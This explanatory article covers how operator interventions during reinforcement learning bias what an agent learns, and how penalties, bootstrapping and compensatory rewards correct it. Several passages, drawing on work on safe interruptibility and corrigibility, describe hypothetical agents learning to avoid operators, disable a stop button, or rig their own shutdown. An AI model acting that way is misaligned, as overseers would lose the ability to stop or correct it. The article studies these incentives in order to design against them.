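# How human interventions during reinforcement learning bias what the agent learns, and how penalties can correct it

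## Interventions and what they do to the learner's data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that score. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. Often a person, the operator, watches the training and steps in when something is about to go wrong. An intervention is any act by which the operator changes what happens during a trial. It may stop a robot arm from breaking itself, but it also changes the data the agent learns from, which now partly reflreflects the operator's actions. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to keep such interventions from biasing what the agent learns. Much of the answer depends on what the training program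 records after an operator has stepped in.

### A corridor with three squares

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains the basic terms with a small robot in a corridor of three squares. A stairwell is to the left of square 1 and a charging dock is to the right of square 3, and reaching either one ends the run. The robot's state is its situation at a given moment, here the number of its square. Its actions are a step left and a step right. After each action it receives a number called the reward, which is 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for anything else, including reaching the stairwell. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

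A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts as 1, the same reward one step later counts as 0.9, and one step after that as 0.81. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and then following a given policy. If the policy is always to step right, then stepping right has a Q-value of 1 in square 3, 0.9 in square 2 and 0.81 in square 1. Stepping left in square 1 leads down the stairwell and has a Q-value of 0.

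The robot starts without these numbers and has to estimate them. After each step the program corrects one entry in a table of estimates:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (target − old estimate)

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next state

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and η is 1, so each update sets the estimate equal to its target. In the first episode, the robot wanders until it steps right from square 3 and receives a reward of 1, so the estimate for that action becomes 1. In the second episode, it steps right from square 2 into square 3. The reward is 0, but square 3 now has an action with an estimated value of 1, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In a third episode, the estimate for stepping right from square 1 becomes 0.81. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. It lets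 the agent learn before an episode ends, but it also lets an error in one estimate spread to the estimates for earlier squares.

The "value of the next state" can be calculated in two ways. Suppose the robot has just stepped from square 2 to square 3 and now, to explore, tries a step left, which has an estimate of 0.81. On-policy learning, of which the Sarsa algorithm is the standard example, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so the target is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. It therefore estimates the value of the behaviour the robot follows, including its exploratory missteps. Off-policy learning, of which Q-learning is the standard example, can use the best available action instead, which gives a target of 0.9. It therefore uses the same data to estimate the value of a different policy. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that off-policy learning can be more efficient because an inferior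 exploratory step need not lower the estimate for the step before it. Off-policy learning can also use steps from any source, including another system's logs or an operator's actions.

### Three ways to step in

The smallest intervention is an override, in which the agent proposes one action and the operator has a different one executed. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) represents overrides by adding a function to the usual model of a decision problem. The function gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's policy. It can represent a supervisor who keeps a car on the road, a fixed list of forbidden actions, or a damaged motor that no longer follows the program's commands.

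A takeover lasts longer than a single override. Orseau and Armstrong treat it as a temporary policy that the operator imposes on the agent, such as one that walks a robot back from the edge of a cliff. Takeovers are common in current robot training. In HIL-SERL, which *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes as a predecessor, a person takes control of the robot and the program keeps the corrective steps as training data. Takeovers make credit assignment harder than single overrides do, because the operator acts for many steps between the agent's last decision and the outcome.

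The operator can also end the episode. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies the emergency stop because it is the simplest form of supervision to deploy. The operator signals only whether to stop or continue, not what the agent should have done. The data also ends at the stop, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have crashed or recovered.

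An intervention threshold is the level of predicted risk, or of lack of progress, at which the operator or an automatic system steps in. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a robot-training method, the automatic trigger fires when progress has stalled for a sustained period. Operators who work like this mostly perform rescues, meaning interventions in episodes that appear to be failing, so the affected episodes are not a random sample of the agent's work.

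### Unaided and supervised value

In the corridor example, the robot in square 1 proposes a step left, towards the stairwell, and an operator always replaces it with a step right. What is the value of "left in square 1"?

Heading for the stairs has two correct values. Its unaided value, with nobody intervening, is 0. Its supervised value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because with the operator on duty the robot lands in square 2, where the best action is worth 0.9. Stepping right is also worth 0.81, so under supervision the robot gains nothing by learning to avoid the stairs. A policy that heads for them scores as well as any other until the robot runs without an operator.

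Interventions can also lead an agent to avoid the behaviour its designers want. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when rain catches the robot outdoors, a person shuts it down and carries it in, for a reward of 0. Per job and without discounting, fetching is worth 1 without interventions and 0.5 with them, while sorting is worth 0.6 either way. A robot that maximises its value with interventions therefore stays indoors, although the designers set the rewards so that it would go out.

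Their formal example shows the same reversal with discounting. In the starting state, the agent can take action b, which earns 0.9 and keeps it there, or action a, which earns 1 and moves it to a second state. In the second state, action a would earn another 1, but with a probability of at least one half the operator forces action b, which earns nothing there. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 2 and always choosing b is worth 1.8. With interruptions, the value of a drops below 1.75, while b stays at 1.8 because an agent that always chooses b never enters the state where the operator acts. More data would not reconcile the two rankings, because the first is accurate without interruptions and the second is accurate with them.

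The right value to estimate depends first on whether the operator will still be there after training. Langlois and Everitt raise the case of a supervisor who keeps a car on the road during training but not once customers drive it. The unaided value is the right target there, because the finished policy has to work without the supervisor's help. If the operator stays for good, the supervised value describes the reward the whole system will receive. It should probably also count the operator's time. The objective in *UniIntervene* does this by subtracting a penalty for every step on which a human intervenes.

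Keeping the operator permanently does not fully solve the problem. An agent that maximises supervised value can raise its score either by doing the job better or by avoiding the operator, and Orseau and Armstrong worry that an agent could learn to disable the stop button. They therefore want the agent to act as though no further interruptions will come, even while interruptions continue. To test each finished policy, Pronovost and colleagues run it without the intervening expert to measure reward and success, and again with the expert to measure how often the expert intervenes.

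### What goes into the record

Suppose the robot is in square 1 of the corridor and proposes going left, but the operator overrides it and sends it right, to square 2, where the best action already has an estimate of 0.9. The learning rate is 1. There are four ways to record this step, and each leaves different numbers in the table.

| Choice | Estimate for "left" in square 1 | Estimate for "right" in square 1 |
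|---|---|---|
| Delete the step | unchanged | unchanged |
| Keep it under the proposed action | 0.81 | unchanged |
| Keep it under the executed action | unchanged | 0.81 |
| Keep it under the proposed action, with a penalty of 1 | −0.19 | unchanged |

Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories from the learner's data is likely to introduce its own bias, even though it leaves the remaining histories unchanged.

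Recording the step under the proposed action treats the operator as part of the environment, so "left" becomes an action that moves the robot right. The resulting estimate is the supervised value. Langlois and Everitt point out that this works when the operator reacts only to the state and the agent's proposed action. It fails when the operator first examines the agent's whole policy, for example by running it in a simulation, because the operator's response then depends on more than the recorded step.

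Recording the step under the executed action credits "right" with the result of stepping right. HIL-SERL records its human corrections this way and, according to *UniIntervene++*, stores them with both the demonstrations and the robot's own online experience. The estimate for "left" stays the same, and if the operator always overrides that move, the learner never gets direct evidence to correct it.

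The reward can change too. An intervention penalty subtracts from the reward when the operator steps in. The penalty of 1 in the table is too large and pushes "left" below its unaided value of 0. A penalty of 0.81 would bring it to exactly 0, but choosing that figure requires already knowing the correct value. A compensatory reward instead adds back what the agent lost because of an intervention. In the warehouse, adding 1 whenever a shutdown spoils a trip would restore the value of fetching boxes to 1.

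The operator may react well after the mistake, so it is not always clear which steps should carry the penalty. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, spreads it over several of the robot's own steps before a takeover. The last step loses an amount λ, the one before it λρ, and the one before that λρ², with ρ no greater than 1. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the deductions are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The penalty decays because it is less certain that earlier steps contributed to the problem.

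### Stopped episodes and true endings

When the robot reaches the dock, there is no next state, so the target for that last step is the reward alone. Training programs use a flag that marks the episode as done and sets the value of everything afterwards to 0.

Now suppose the operator presses stop just after the robot steps from square 2 into square 3. If the program raises the same flag, the target is 0, and the estimate for stepping right in square 2 falls from 0.9 to 0, even though the robot was one step from the dock and had done nothing wrong. If the program instead bootstraps from square 3, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the estimate stays at 0.9.

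*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software interface for such tasks, calls the two cases termination and truncation. Termination means that the state itself ended the episode, through success or failure, and the value afterwards is 0. Truncation means that time ran out on an episode that could have continued, and the learner should use an estimate of the last state's value. In the paper's example of a car race, if crossing the line is a termination, the agent has no reason to avoid a crash just beyond it, whereas if it is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on.

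*Gymnasium* defines truncation in terms of time limits, but Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue for bootstrapping after any early ending that the environment did not cause. They tested the idea on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where each move carried a penalty of 1 and episodes stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the cut-off as a real ending always headed for the nearest goal, while one that bootstrapped at the cut-off learned to go for the more rewarding goal. In a harder test, a simulated one-legged robot trained with bootstrapping in 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

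Pronovost and colleagues compare the learning targets for an operator's emergency stop when it is recorded as a termination and as a truncation. Let e be 1 if the operator stopped the agent on this step and 0 if not, and let V(s′) be the estimated value of the state it had reached. A termination gives the target −e, and a truncation gives −e + γV(s′). They tested the difference on a simulated moon lander with the penalty set to zero, so further training should have left the starting policy unchanged. When stops were marked as terminations, the policy still shifted towards avoiding them, and its success rate collapsed. An agent whose episode has ended can't collect the remaining rewards, so the termination flag acts as a hidden penalty equal to their value.

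The hidden term can also be negative. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the task is finished, the return after the stop is negative, and replacing it with 0 makes being stopped seem better than continuing. This gives the agent an incentive to seek interventions.

Truncation needs a believable estimate of what would have followed the stop. If the operator stops every episode at the same place, the agent never sees what lies beyond it. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on reliable predictions, and they recommend varying the starting states so that the agent explores enough to make them. The program must also supply the value of the interrupted state separately, because in a stored run of many episodes, the entry after a stop belongs to the start of the next episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of routines for these calculations, does this.

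Some stops are true endings, because the robot may already have fallen down the stairs when the operator presses the button. In other cases, the operator will remain in service and a stopped job will earn nothing more, so 0 is the correct supervised value.

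## Rescued cases in a trial of two options

The simplest setting for studying the problem is a trial with one decision per run. The learner has no next state to evaluate, so it does not bootstrap. It tries each option many times, averages the recorded results and picks the option with the higher average.

In this invented example, a company tests two control programs, A and B, for a delivery cart, giving each 1,000 runs while an operator watches. A run scores 1 if the cart arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Without help, A would succeed in 60% of its runs and B in 70%, so B is the better choice for a cart that will later drive alone. When A fails, it drifts slowly off its route, so the operator has time to take over and rescues 90% of the runs that would have failed. When B fails, it tips over at corners with little warning, and the operator rescues only 10% of those runs. Every rescued run ends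 with the cart arriving.

### Keeping, deleting or penalising the rescued runs

Of A's 1,000 runs, 400 are heading for failure and the operator saves 360 of them. If the company counts the saved runs as successes, A's average is 0.96. Of B's 1,000 runs, 300 are heading for failure and the operator saves 30, so B's average is 0.73. The learner picks A, and once the operator leaves, the cart fails 100 more times per thousand runs than it would have with B. A longer trial would not help, because the averages would just move closer to 0.96 and 0.73.

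Deleting the rescued runs barely changes this. A keeps 640 runs, 600 of them successful, for an average of 0.94. B keeps 970 runs, 700 of them successful, for an average of 0.72. Deletion removes the operator's successes, but those were runs that the program was about to fail, and A had twelve times as many of them as B. In a task with several steps, deletion also discards the decisions that led up to the rescue.

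Suppose instead that the company keeps every run and subtracts 1 for each rescue. A rescued run then scores 1 − 1 = 0, which is what the cart would have scored alone. A's average becomes 0.96 − 0.36 = 0.60 and B's becomes 0.73 − 0.03 = 0.70.

| Treatment of rescued runs | A | B | Learner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as successes | 0.96 | 0.73 | A |
| Delete | 0.94 | 0.72 | A |
| Keep, with a penalty of 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |

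If the operator is going to stay, 0.96 and 0.73 are the correct supervised values, and A will deliver more parcels. The company may still want to charge for the operator's time. If each rescue costs as much as k successful deliveries, A is worth 0.96 − 0.36k and B is worth 0.73 − 0.03k, so A stays ahead until k reaches about 0.70. This charge is also an intervention penalty, but its size depends on the cost of the operator's work, while the size of a penalty meant to recover the unaided value depends on how much the rescue changed the result. The two amounts need not be equal, so a designer who uses one number for both purposes will probably get at least one of them wrong.

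### How large the penalty should be

The penalty of 1 worked because every rescue turned a certain 0 into a 1. To find the right penalty in general, consider a single option. Let c be the penalty and p the share of the option's runs in which the operator intervenes. Let g be the average gain in those runs, which is the result with the operator's help minus the result the option would have had alone.

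In a run without an intervention, the recorded score is the unaided score, so the error is 0. In a run with an intervention, the recorded score is the assisted result minus c, and it differs from the unaided score by g − c on average. Since interventions make up a share p of all runs, the error in the option's average is:

error = p × (g − c)

With no penalty, the error is 0.36 × 1 = 0.36 for A and 0.03 × 1 = 0.03 for B, which matches the table. If p is above 0, the error is zero only when c equals g. Each option's unbiased penalty is therefore the average gain among its intervened runs.

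If only 80% of the operator's rescues succeeded, g would be 0.8. A penalty of 1 would then be too large, and would lower A's average to 0.528 and B's to 0.694. The excess penalty is the same for each rescue, but A is rescued twelve times as often as B.

The gain can also be negative. In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse, where shutdowns spoiled half the outdoor trips, p is 0.5 and g is −1. The error is −0.5, and the unbiased "penalty" is −1, so subtracting it adds the compensatory reward of 1.

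The formula assumes that the record includes every intervention. If the operator nudges the cart back on course and nobody logs it, the average includes the gain but not the penalty. If the company logs only half of A's rescues, a penalty of 1 leaves A at 0.78, and the learner picks it again.

### False alarms and the threshold

So far the operator has stepped in only when a run was going to fail. Now suppose the company tells the operator to intervene at a lower level of apparent risk. B takes corners fast, which looks alarming even when the cart would have stayed upright, so the operator now also interrupts 20% of the B runs that would have succeeded anyway. These 140 runs still end well. The operator doesn't interrupt A's successful runs, because they look calm. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the lower threshold catches no additional failures.

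B's recorded success rate is still 0.73, but the operator now intervenes in 170 of its runs instead of 30. The penalty of 1, which corrected the comparison before, now lowers B's average to 0.73 − 0.17 = 0.56, below A's 0.60, so the learner picks the wrong program again. Only 30 of the 170 interventions changed the result, so B's average gain per intervention, and therefore its unbiased penalty, is 0.03/0.17, or about 0.18, while A's is still 1.

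A common penalty c can restore the order if it is large enough. B overtakes A when 0.73 − 0.17c > 0.96 − 0.36c, or when c exceeds 0.23/0.19, about 1.21.

| Penalty per intervention | A | B | Learner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.73 | A |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 | A |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.39 | B |
| 1 for A, 0.18 for B | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |

With a penalty of 2, the learner picks B, but its values for A and B are both far too low. This becomes a problem if there is a third program, C, that succeeds in 55% of its runs and never causes the operator to step in. Any common penalty above 1.21 puts A and B below 0.53, so the learner picks C for avoiding interventions, even though C is the worst of the three without help.

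False alarms also change the effect of deleting interrupted runs. Without its 170 interrupted runs, B has 560 successes in 830 runs, an average of 0.67. Deletion made B look slightly better than it was when there were no false alarms, but now makes it look worse because most of the deleted runs are successes.

A company would not necessarily avoid these problems by applying the same threshold to every option. The threshold fixes the level of risk at which the operator steps in, but options differ in how often they cross that level and how far they tend to exceed it. Suppose the operator had a perfectly accurate risk estimate and intervened whenever the chance of failure was above 15%. One program's alarms might all come from runs that were certain to fail, while another's came from runs with an 18% chance of failing. If every intervention succeeded, the average gains would be 1 and 0.18.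 The company could in principle set a different threshold for each program so that the errors were equal, but it would need to know the gains first.

### Measuring the gain by withholding help

The gain from a takeover is hard to know because nobody sees what the cart would have done alone. An experiment can estimate the average gain. Each time a run crosses the threshold, the operator holds back with a probability of one in ten. Because chance alone decides which of these runs get help, the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between their average results estimates the gain.

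The operator would hold back in about 36 of A's 360 alarms. All 36 of those carts would fail and all the assisted ones would arrive, so the estimated gain is 1. The operator would hold back in about 17 of B's 170 alarms at the lower threshold. Of those 17 carts, 14 would arrive anyway and 3 would fail, so the estimated gain is 3/17, or 0.18. The second estimate is rough because, with only 17 withheld runs, its standard error is about 0.09, half the estimate.

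The experiment causes 36 lost deliveries for A and 3 for B. On average, the harm equals the number of withheld interventions times the gain, so measuring the gain does the most harm where the operator's help matters most. That may be acceptable for parcels, but it is much harder to defend when the failing case is a patient.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) defends a form of withholding in medicine. It deals with risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of a bad event such as a stroke. Doctors treat the patients with high scores, the treatment works, and the records then show those patients doing well. A new score fitted to these records will rate similar patients as safer than they would be untreated. The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure.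 Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors want to give it only to the women who need it. An update that ignored the aspirin could lead them to miss those women.

A biased score can even look accurate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If the score is 30%, the doctor might choose a milder treatment, which brings the true risk to 30%. The score then matches the true risk, and further updates on the same kind of data wouldn't change it, although it misleads the doctor about how much treatment the person needs.

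Their solution is to randomly choose a holdout set of patients who receive no score. Doctors treat these patients according to the best practice available without a score, and researchers fit the next score to the patients' results. They say it is not enough to use patients who had a score but went untreated. Doctors had reasons for not treating those patients, so the group is not a random sample. The runs an operator chooses to ignore would not be a random sample either.

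They acknowledge that the method looks ethically doubtful, but argue that a holdout set confines the harm from poor predictions to a small group, while a biased score affects everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm from using holdout sets can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) for a population of size N. At that rate, a population a thousand times larger would have only about a hundred times the total harm, or about a tenth as much per person.

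That is a reasonable argument for withholding a risk score, since patients in the holdout set still see a doctor who can prescribe aspirin, but it is a much weaker argument for withholding a rescue. An operator who holds back while a patient visibly gets worse allows harm to that particular person, and better outcomes on average don't settle whether that is permissible. Withholding is easier to justify for early, precautionary interventions, where the operator can still step in later if holding back proves to be a mistake. But the later rescue would hide part of the effect of withholding, so the experiment would measure the gain from stepping in early rather than from stepping in at all.

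### Rescue medication in drug trials

The same problem arises in drug trials when a patient on a weak treatment starts taking something stronger, known as rescue medication. Slides from EFSPI (2025), a European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, give an example. One patient would score 7 on a drug. On a placebo, the same patient would stop because it wasn't working, take rescue medication and score 6. Subtracting gives a benefit of 1, which the slide marks with three question marks. The score of 6 partly reflects the rescue medication, and nobody knows what the patient would have scored on the placebo alone.

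The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) is the regulators' guideline for such cases. Under this guideline, researchers should define the effect they want to estimate, called the estimand, before the trial. Taking rescue medication is an intercurrent event, which is an event after treatment starts that affects what the measurements mean or whether they exist. The guideline lists several strategies for handling these events, and three correspond closely to the choices in the cart trial.

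Under the treatment policy strategy, analysts use the patient's final result whether or not the patient took rescue medication. Under a composite strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome. For example, a patient who stops a treatment because of its toxicity may count as a failure. Under a hypothetical strategy, analysts estimate what the result would have been under other conditions, such as if no rescue medication had been available. In the cart trial, these strategies would estimate the following values.

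| Strategy | A | B, few alarms | B, with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Composite, intervention counts as failure | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Hypothetical, no operator available | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The treatment policy strategy gives the supervised value. The composite strategy gives the same numbers as a penalty of 1, including the 0.56 that misled the learner. That number is correct if the company's goal is for the cart to arrive without anyone touching it, but wrong as the success rate of a cart driving alone, because some of the interventions came from a nervous operator.

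The hypothetical strategy aims to estimate the unaided value, which the company wants but the trial does not directly measure. Analysts have to replace the results recorded after the rescue with estimates of what would have happened without it, and those estimates rest on assumptions that are hard to check. The European Medicines Agency accepts that what would have happened without rescue medication can be an important question. It is more sceptical of asking what would have happened if patients who stopped a drug because of its side effects had kept taking it, since being unable to tolerate a drug is itself evidence against it.

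The guideline also requires a precise description of the imagined situation. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that none is available, or that this patient doesn't need any. In the cart trial, the first meaning gives A a value of 0.60. Under the second, the company might look only at runs that needed no rescue, which gives 0.94. The European Medicines Agency warns against comparing groups formed by what happened to patients during the trial, because patients who have an event on one treatment often differ from those who have it on the other. Deleting rescued runs creates this mismatch, since it removes 360 bad runs from A and only 30 from B.

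Statisticians still disagree about how far to depart from treatment policy. Fleming (2025) regrets that, under the guideline's influence, many trials have proposed hypothetical and similar strategies for their main results. Treatment policy keeps every patient in their randomly assigned group, which protects the comparison between the groups. EIWG (2025), a set of questions to the people who wrote the guideline, records that some people also favor treatment policy because it can cover events that nobody identified in advance. A hypothetical analysis can't do this because it has to name the event it removes.

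Trials of learning systems could easily adopt one of the guideline's suggestions. When researchers use the treatment policy strategy, they can also report how many patients in each group took additional medication. For the carts, the company would report 0.96 with help in 36% of runs and 0.73 with help in 3%. Readers couldn't work out the unaided values from those figures, but they could see that A's lead may be due to the operator's help.

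### Insulin doses and toothbrushing reminders

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a system called RL-DITR on 16 hospital patients in Shanghai. They had trained it on the records of 12,981 patients, with rewards for healthy blood sugar and an added incentive to stay close to the doses doctors had prescribed. The system recommended insulin doses for up to five days, and the treating physician confirmed them twice a day and could reject any of them. Physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations, and average blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24.

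The main text doesn't separately analyze the recommendations that physicians rejected, so the result describes the system and the physicians together, as under treatment policy. Without a control group, it also can't show how much of the improvement would have happened under ordinary hospital care. The rejections probably matter little for the average. If each one had improved that patient's blood sugar by 2 mmol/L, the formula gives an error of about 0.098 × 2, or 0.2 mmol/L, compared with a fall of 2.5 mmol/L. They could matter much more for safety. No patient had severe low blood sugar, but the roughly one in ten doses that physicians rejected may well have included the dangerous ones.

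Older patient records cannot fill this gap. Wang and colleagues found that past patients had better blood sugar control when their doctors happened to prescribe doses close to the system's suggestion. But doctors may prescribe unusual doses to the patients who are hardest to treat, and those patients would have done worse on any dose.

In an earlier test by the same researchers, endocrinologists reviewed 40 dosing plans twice, at least two weeks apart. They adopted 77.5% of the plans the second time, more than the first, and the researchers attributed the increase to growing trust in the system. If the doctors had stopped rejecting doses that were fine all along, the average gain per rejection would have risen, and so would the unbiased penalty. A penalty measured at the start of a trial could therefore be wrong by the end.

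*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a related system, run by an overlapping team who describe it as AI-based rather than as reinforcement learning. They assigned 149 patients either to the system, with physicians reviewing its doses, or to senior physicians working without it. Patients in the system's group spent 76.4% of the time in the target blood sugar range, compared with 73.6% in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, and its lower end was above the −6 limit the researchers had set in advance for calling the system "not inferior".

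Physicians adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. The main text does not analyse the other eight separately. The group had at most 375 patient-days, so eight affected days would be about 2% of the total. Even if all eight would otherwise have been entirely out of range, the group's average would drop by about two points and the lower end of the interval would move to about −5. The conclusion would still hold, provided that no rejection had effects lasting beyond a day.

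In the Oralytics trial, software faults rather than doctors replaced the algorithm's decisions. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that decided twice a day whether to send each participant a phone message encouraging good toothbrushing. It kept learning during the trial and was updated every Sunday. The trial enrolled 79 people for 70 days each, but the researchers analysed only 72 of them because an engineering fault had spoiled the data of the other seven.

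The paper describes no way for clinicians to override individual messages. The researchers wanted the algorithm to run without improvised changes so that others could replicate the trial. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that staff instead checked every day how many messages each participant had received, and contacted the engineers if the number was outside set limits.

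When the software failed, one of three backup procedures took over. If a participant's phone couldn't get a new schedule, it used the last one it had. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it chose each action with a probability of 0.5. If the data for an update was faulty or missing, the system stored it but did not use it for learning. The incidents that Trella and colleagues list add up to 109 participant-days out of roughly 5,500, or about 2%.

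Leaving data out is much safer here than in the cart trial. Server crashes are unrelated to how well a person is about to brush, so the missing cases should resemble the rest. Faults tied to one person's phone might be an exception, since people who rarely use the app may also brush differently.

The Oralytics trial also provides an example of random withholding when little is at stake. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026), which uses data from the trial, calls the design a micro-randomised trial, meaning that chance repeatedly decides whether each participant receives a message. The messages are the algorithm's own actions rather than an operator's interventions, but comparing outcomes when they are sent and withheld reveals their effect in the same way. Trella and colleagues used simulations to check which of the algorithm's apparent discoveries could be due to chance.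 They found evidence that a message helped in the evening when a person had been brushing poorly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. They also found evidence that a message was ineffective in the morning for someone who already brushed almost ideally, had received more messages and had used the app. In a third situation, a morning after poor brushing, the apparent benefit was probably due to chance.

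## Deleting or reweighting interrupted episodes

Deleting interrupted runs misled the learner in the cart trial, but it gives the right answer for Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot. On half the outdoor trips, it rains and the operator carries the robot inside, so the robot earns a reward of 0 instead of 1. A learner that keeps every trip therefore values going out at 0.5 and prefers sorting boxes indoors, which earns 0.6. If the learner deletes the rainy trips, going out averages 1 and the learner prefers it.

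These figures simplify the paper's diagram by treating each trip as a single choice. The diagram splits a trip into a step outside that earns 0 and a step back with the box that earns 1. If every step took equally long, fetching would earn 0.5 per step even in dry weather, less than sorting earns. The example only works if we compare a whole trip with a single round of sorting.

Deletion works here because the rain is unrelated to what a trip would have earned. Every rained-off trip would have earned 1, so the dry trips represent them fairly. In a modified example, half the boxes are heavy and earn 1.9, while the other half are light and earn 0.1, so the average is still 1. But heavy boxes keep the robot outside longer, so rain stops three quarters of the heavy trips and only one quarter of the light ones. Of 200 trips, deletion leaves 25 heavy and 75 light, with an average of 0.55. The robot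 stays inside again, even though it still rains on half the trips.

### Paying the agent for an interruption

The learner can also keep the rainy trips and add a compensatory reward of 1 for each shutdown, so that going out again averages 1. This reward is an intervention penalty with the opposite sign.

A smaller compensation would be enough to send the robot outside. With a compensation of c, going out earns an average reward of 0.5 + 0.5c, which is more than 0.6 once c exceeds 0.2. But the compensation can also be too large. If c is 1.5, a rainy trip earns more than a dry one, so a robot that can see the clouds does best by waiting for rain.

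Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove in *Corrigibility* that both errors can occur in an agent with a shutdown button. The agent will give up some reward to stop people from pressing the button if the payoff after a shutdown is too low, or to get them to press it if the payoff is too high. They point out that the second case could be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm until somebody shuts it down.

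The payment therefore has to match what the interruption cost. Orseau and Armstrong credit the idea to earlier work by Armstrong. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, considers an agent that pursues one goal, u, until a signal switches it to another goal, v. At the switch, the agent receives a one-off correction:

compensation = expected u if the switch fails − expected v if the switch succeeds

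In the warehouse, the robot would have earned 1 if the shutdown had failed and earns 0 when it succeeds, so the compensation is 1 − 0 = 1. Armstrong proves that an agent with this correction pursues u before the switch and v afterwards as well as it can, and gains nothing by blocking or causing the switch.

The subtraction makes no difference in the warehouse, but it matters when the new goal offers a high reward. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) gives the example of a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Without a correction, the robot gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. Subtracting the expected drink sales when the robot moves from the door to the bar removes this incentive, so the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

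The same difference can correct for a change of behaviour when the goal stays the same. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) sets the compensatory reward to the agent's own value estimate before the change minus its estimate after it. This reward is zero for off-policy learners, because their estimates don't depend on the policy they are made to follow. Pronovost and colleagues bootstrap after an emergency stop, which also works like a compensatory reward because it adds back the value that a termination would remove.

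### Which uninterrupted cases to compare

To calculate the compensation, the designer needs to know how much reward the agent would have received without the interruption. Soares and colleagues take this from the cases in which nobody presses the button. For each action, they set the compensation so that the agent expects the same total reward whether or not someone presses the button.

They also show that this compensation can reward an agent for causing its own shutdown. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed cases average 10. The compensation raises the pressed cases to 10 as well, so building the arm looks twice as good as watching, even though the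 coin still lands tails half the time.

Deleting every run with a button press would give the same two numbers, 5 for watching and 10 for building the arm. This is because, under this form of compensation, the expected total for each action is its average over uninterrupted cases, which deletion also estimates. The two methods therefore share a weakness when interruptions tend to follow bad luck.

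The formula in *indifference utility functions* avoids the problem by comparing two cases in which someone has pressed the button, one where the change goes through and one where it fails. Armstrong had earlier pictured this as a signal travelling along a wire, with a random device that very occasionally blocks it. If the arm presses the button after tails and the device blocks the signal, the agent gets 0, because the coin has still landed tails. The right compensation then brings the pressed cases up to 0, so building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

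This makes the same comparison as randomly withholding help in the cart trial. An agent with an accurate model of the world can calculate what would happen after a blocked signal even if no signal is ever blocked. A learner that relies on recorded episodes needs some signals to be blocked, and the more rarely that happens, the longer it takes to get a usable estimate.

Compensation also gives the agent no reason to keep the shutdown system working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery. It could make the machines stop when somebody presses the button, but it wouldn't give up even a tiny amount of payoff to do so. Failing to stop the machines would lower its payoff after a shutdown, but the compensation would rise by the same amount.

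### How deletion reverses a choice

To support their warning about deletion, Orseau and Armstrong cite an example in which the agent starts in state s0 and chooses between a and b. Option b leads to an expected reward of 1/2 on the next step, so its value is γ/2. Option a leads to state s1, where chance determines whether the agent goes to s3 or s4, whatever action it takes. The true value of a is γ/3, so the agent should choose b.

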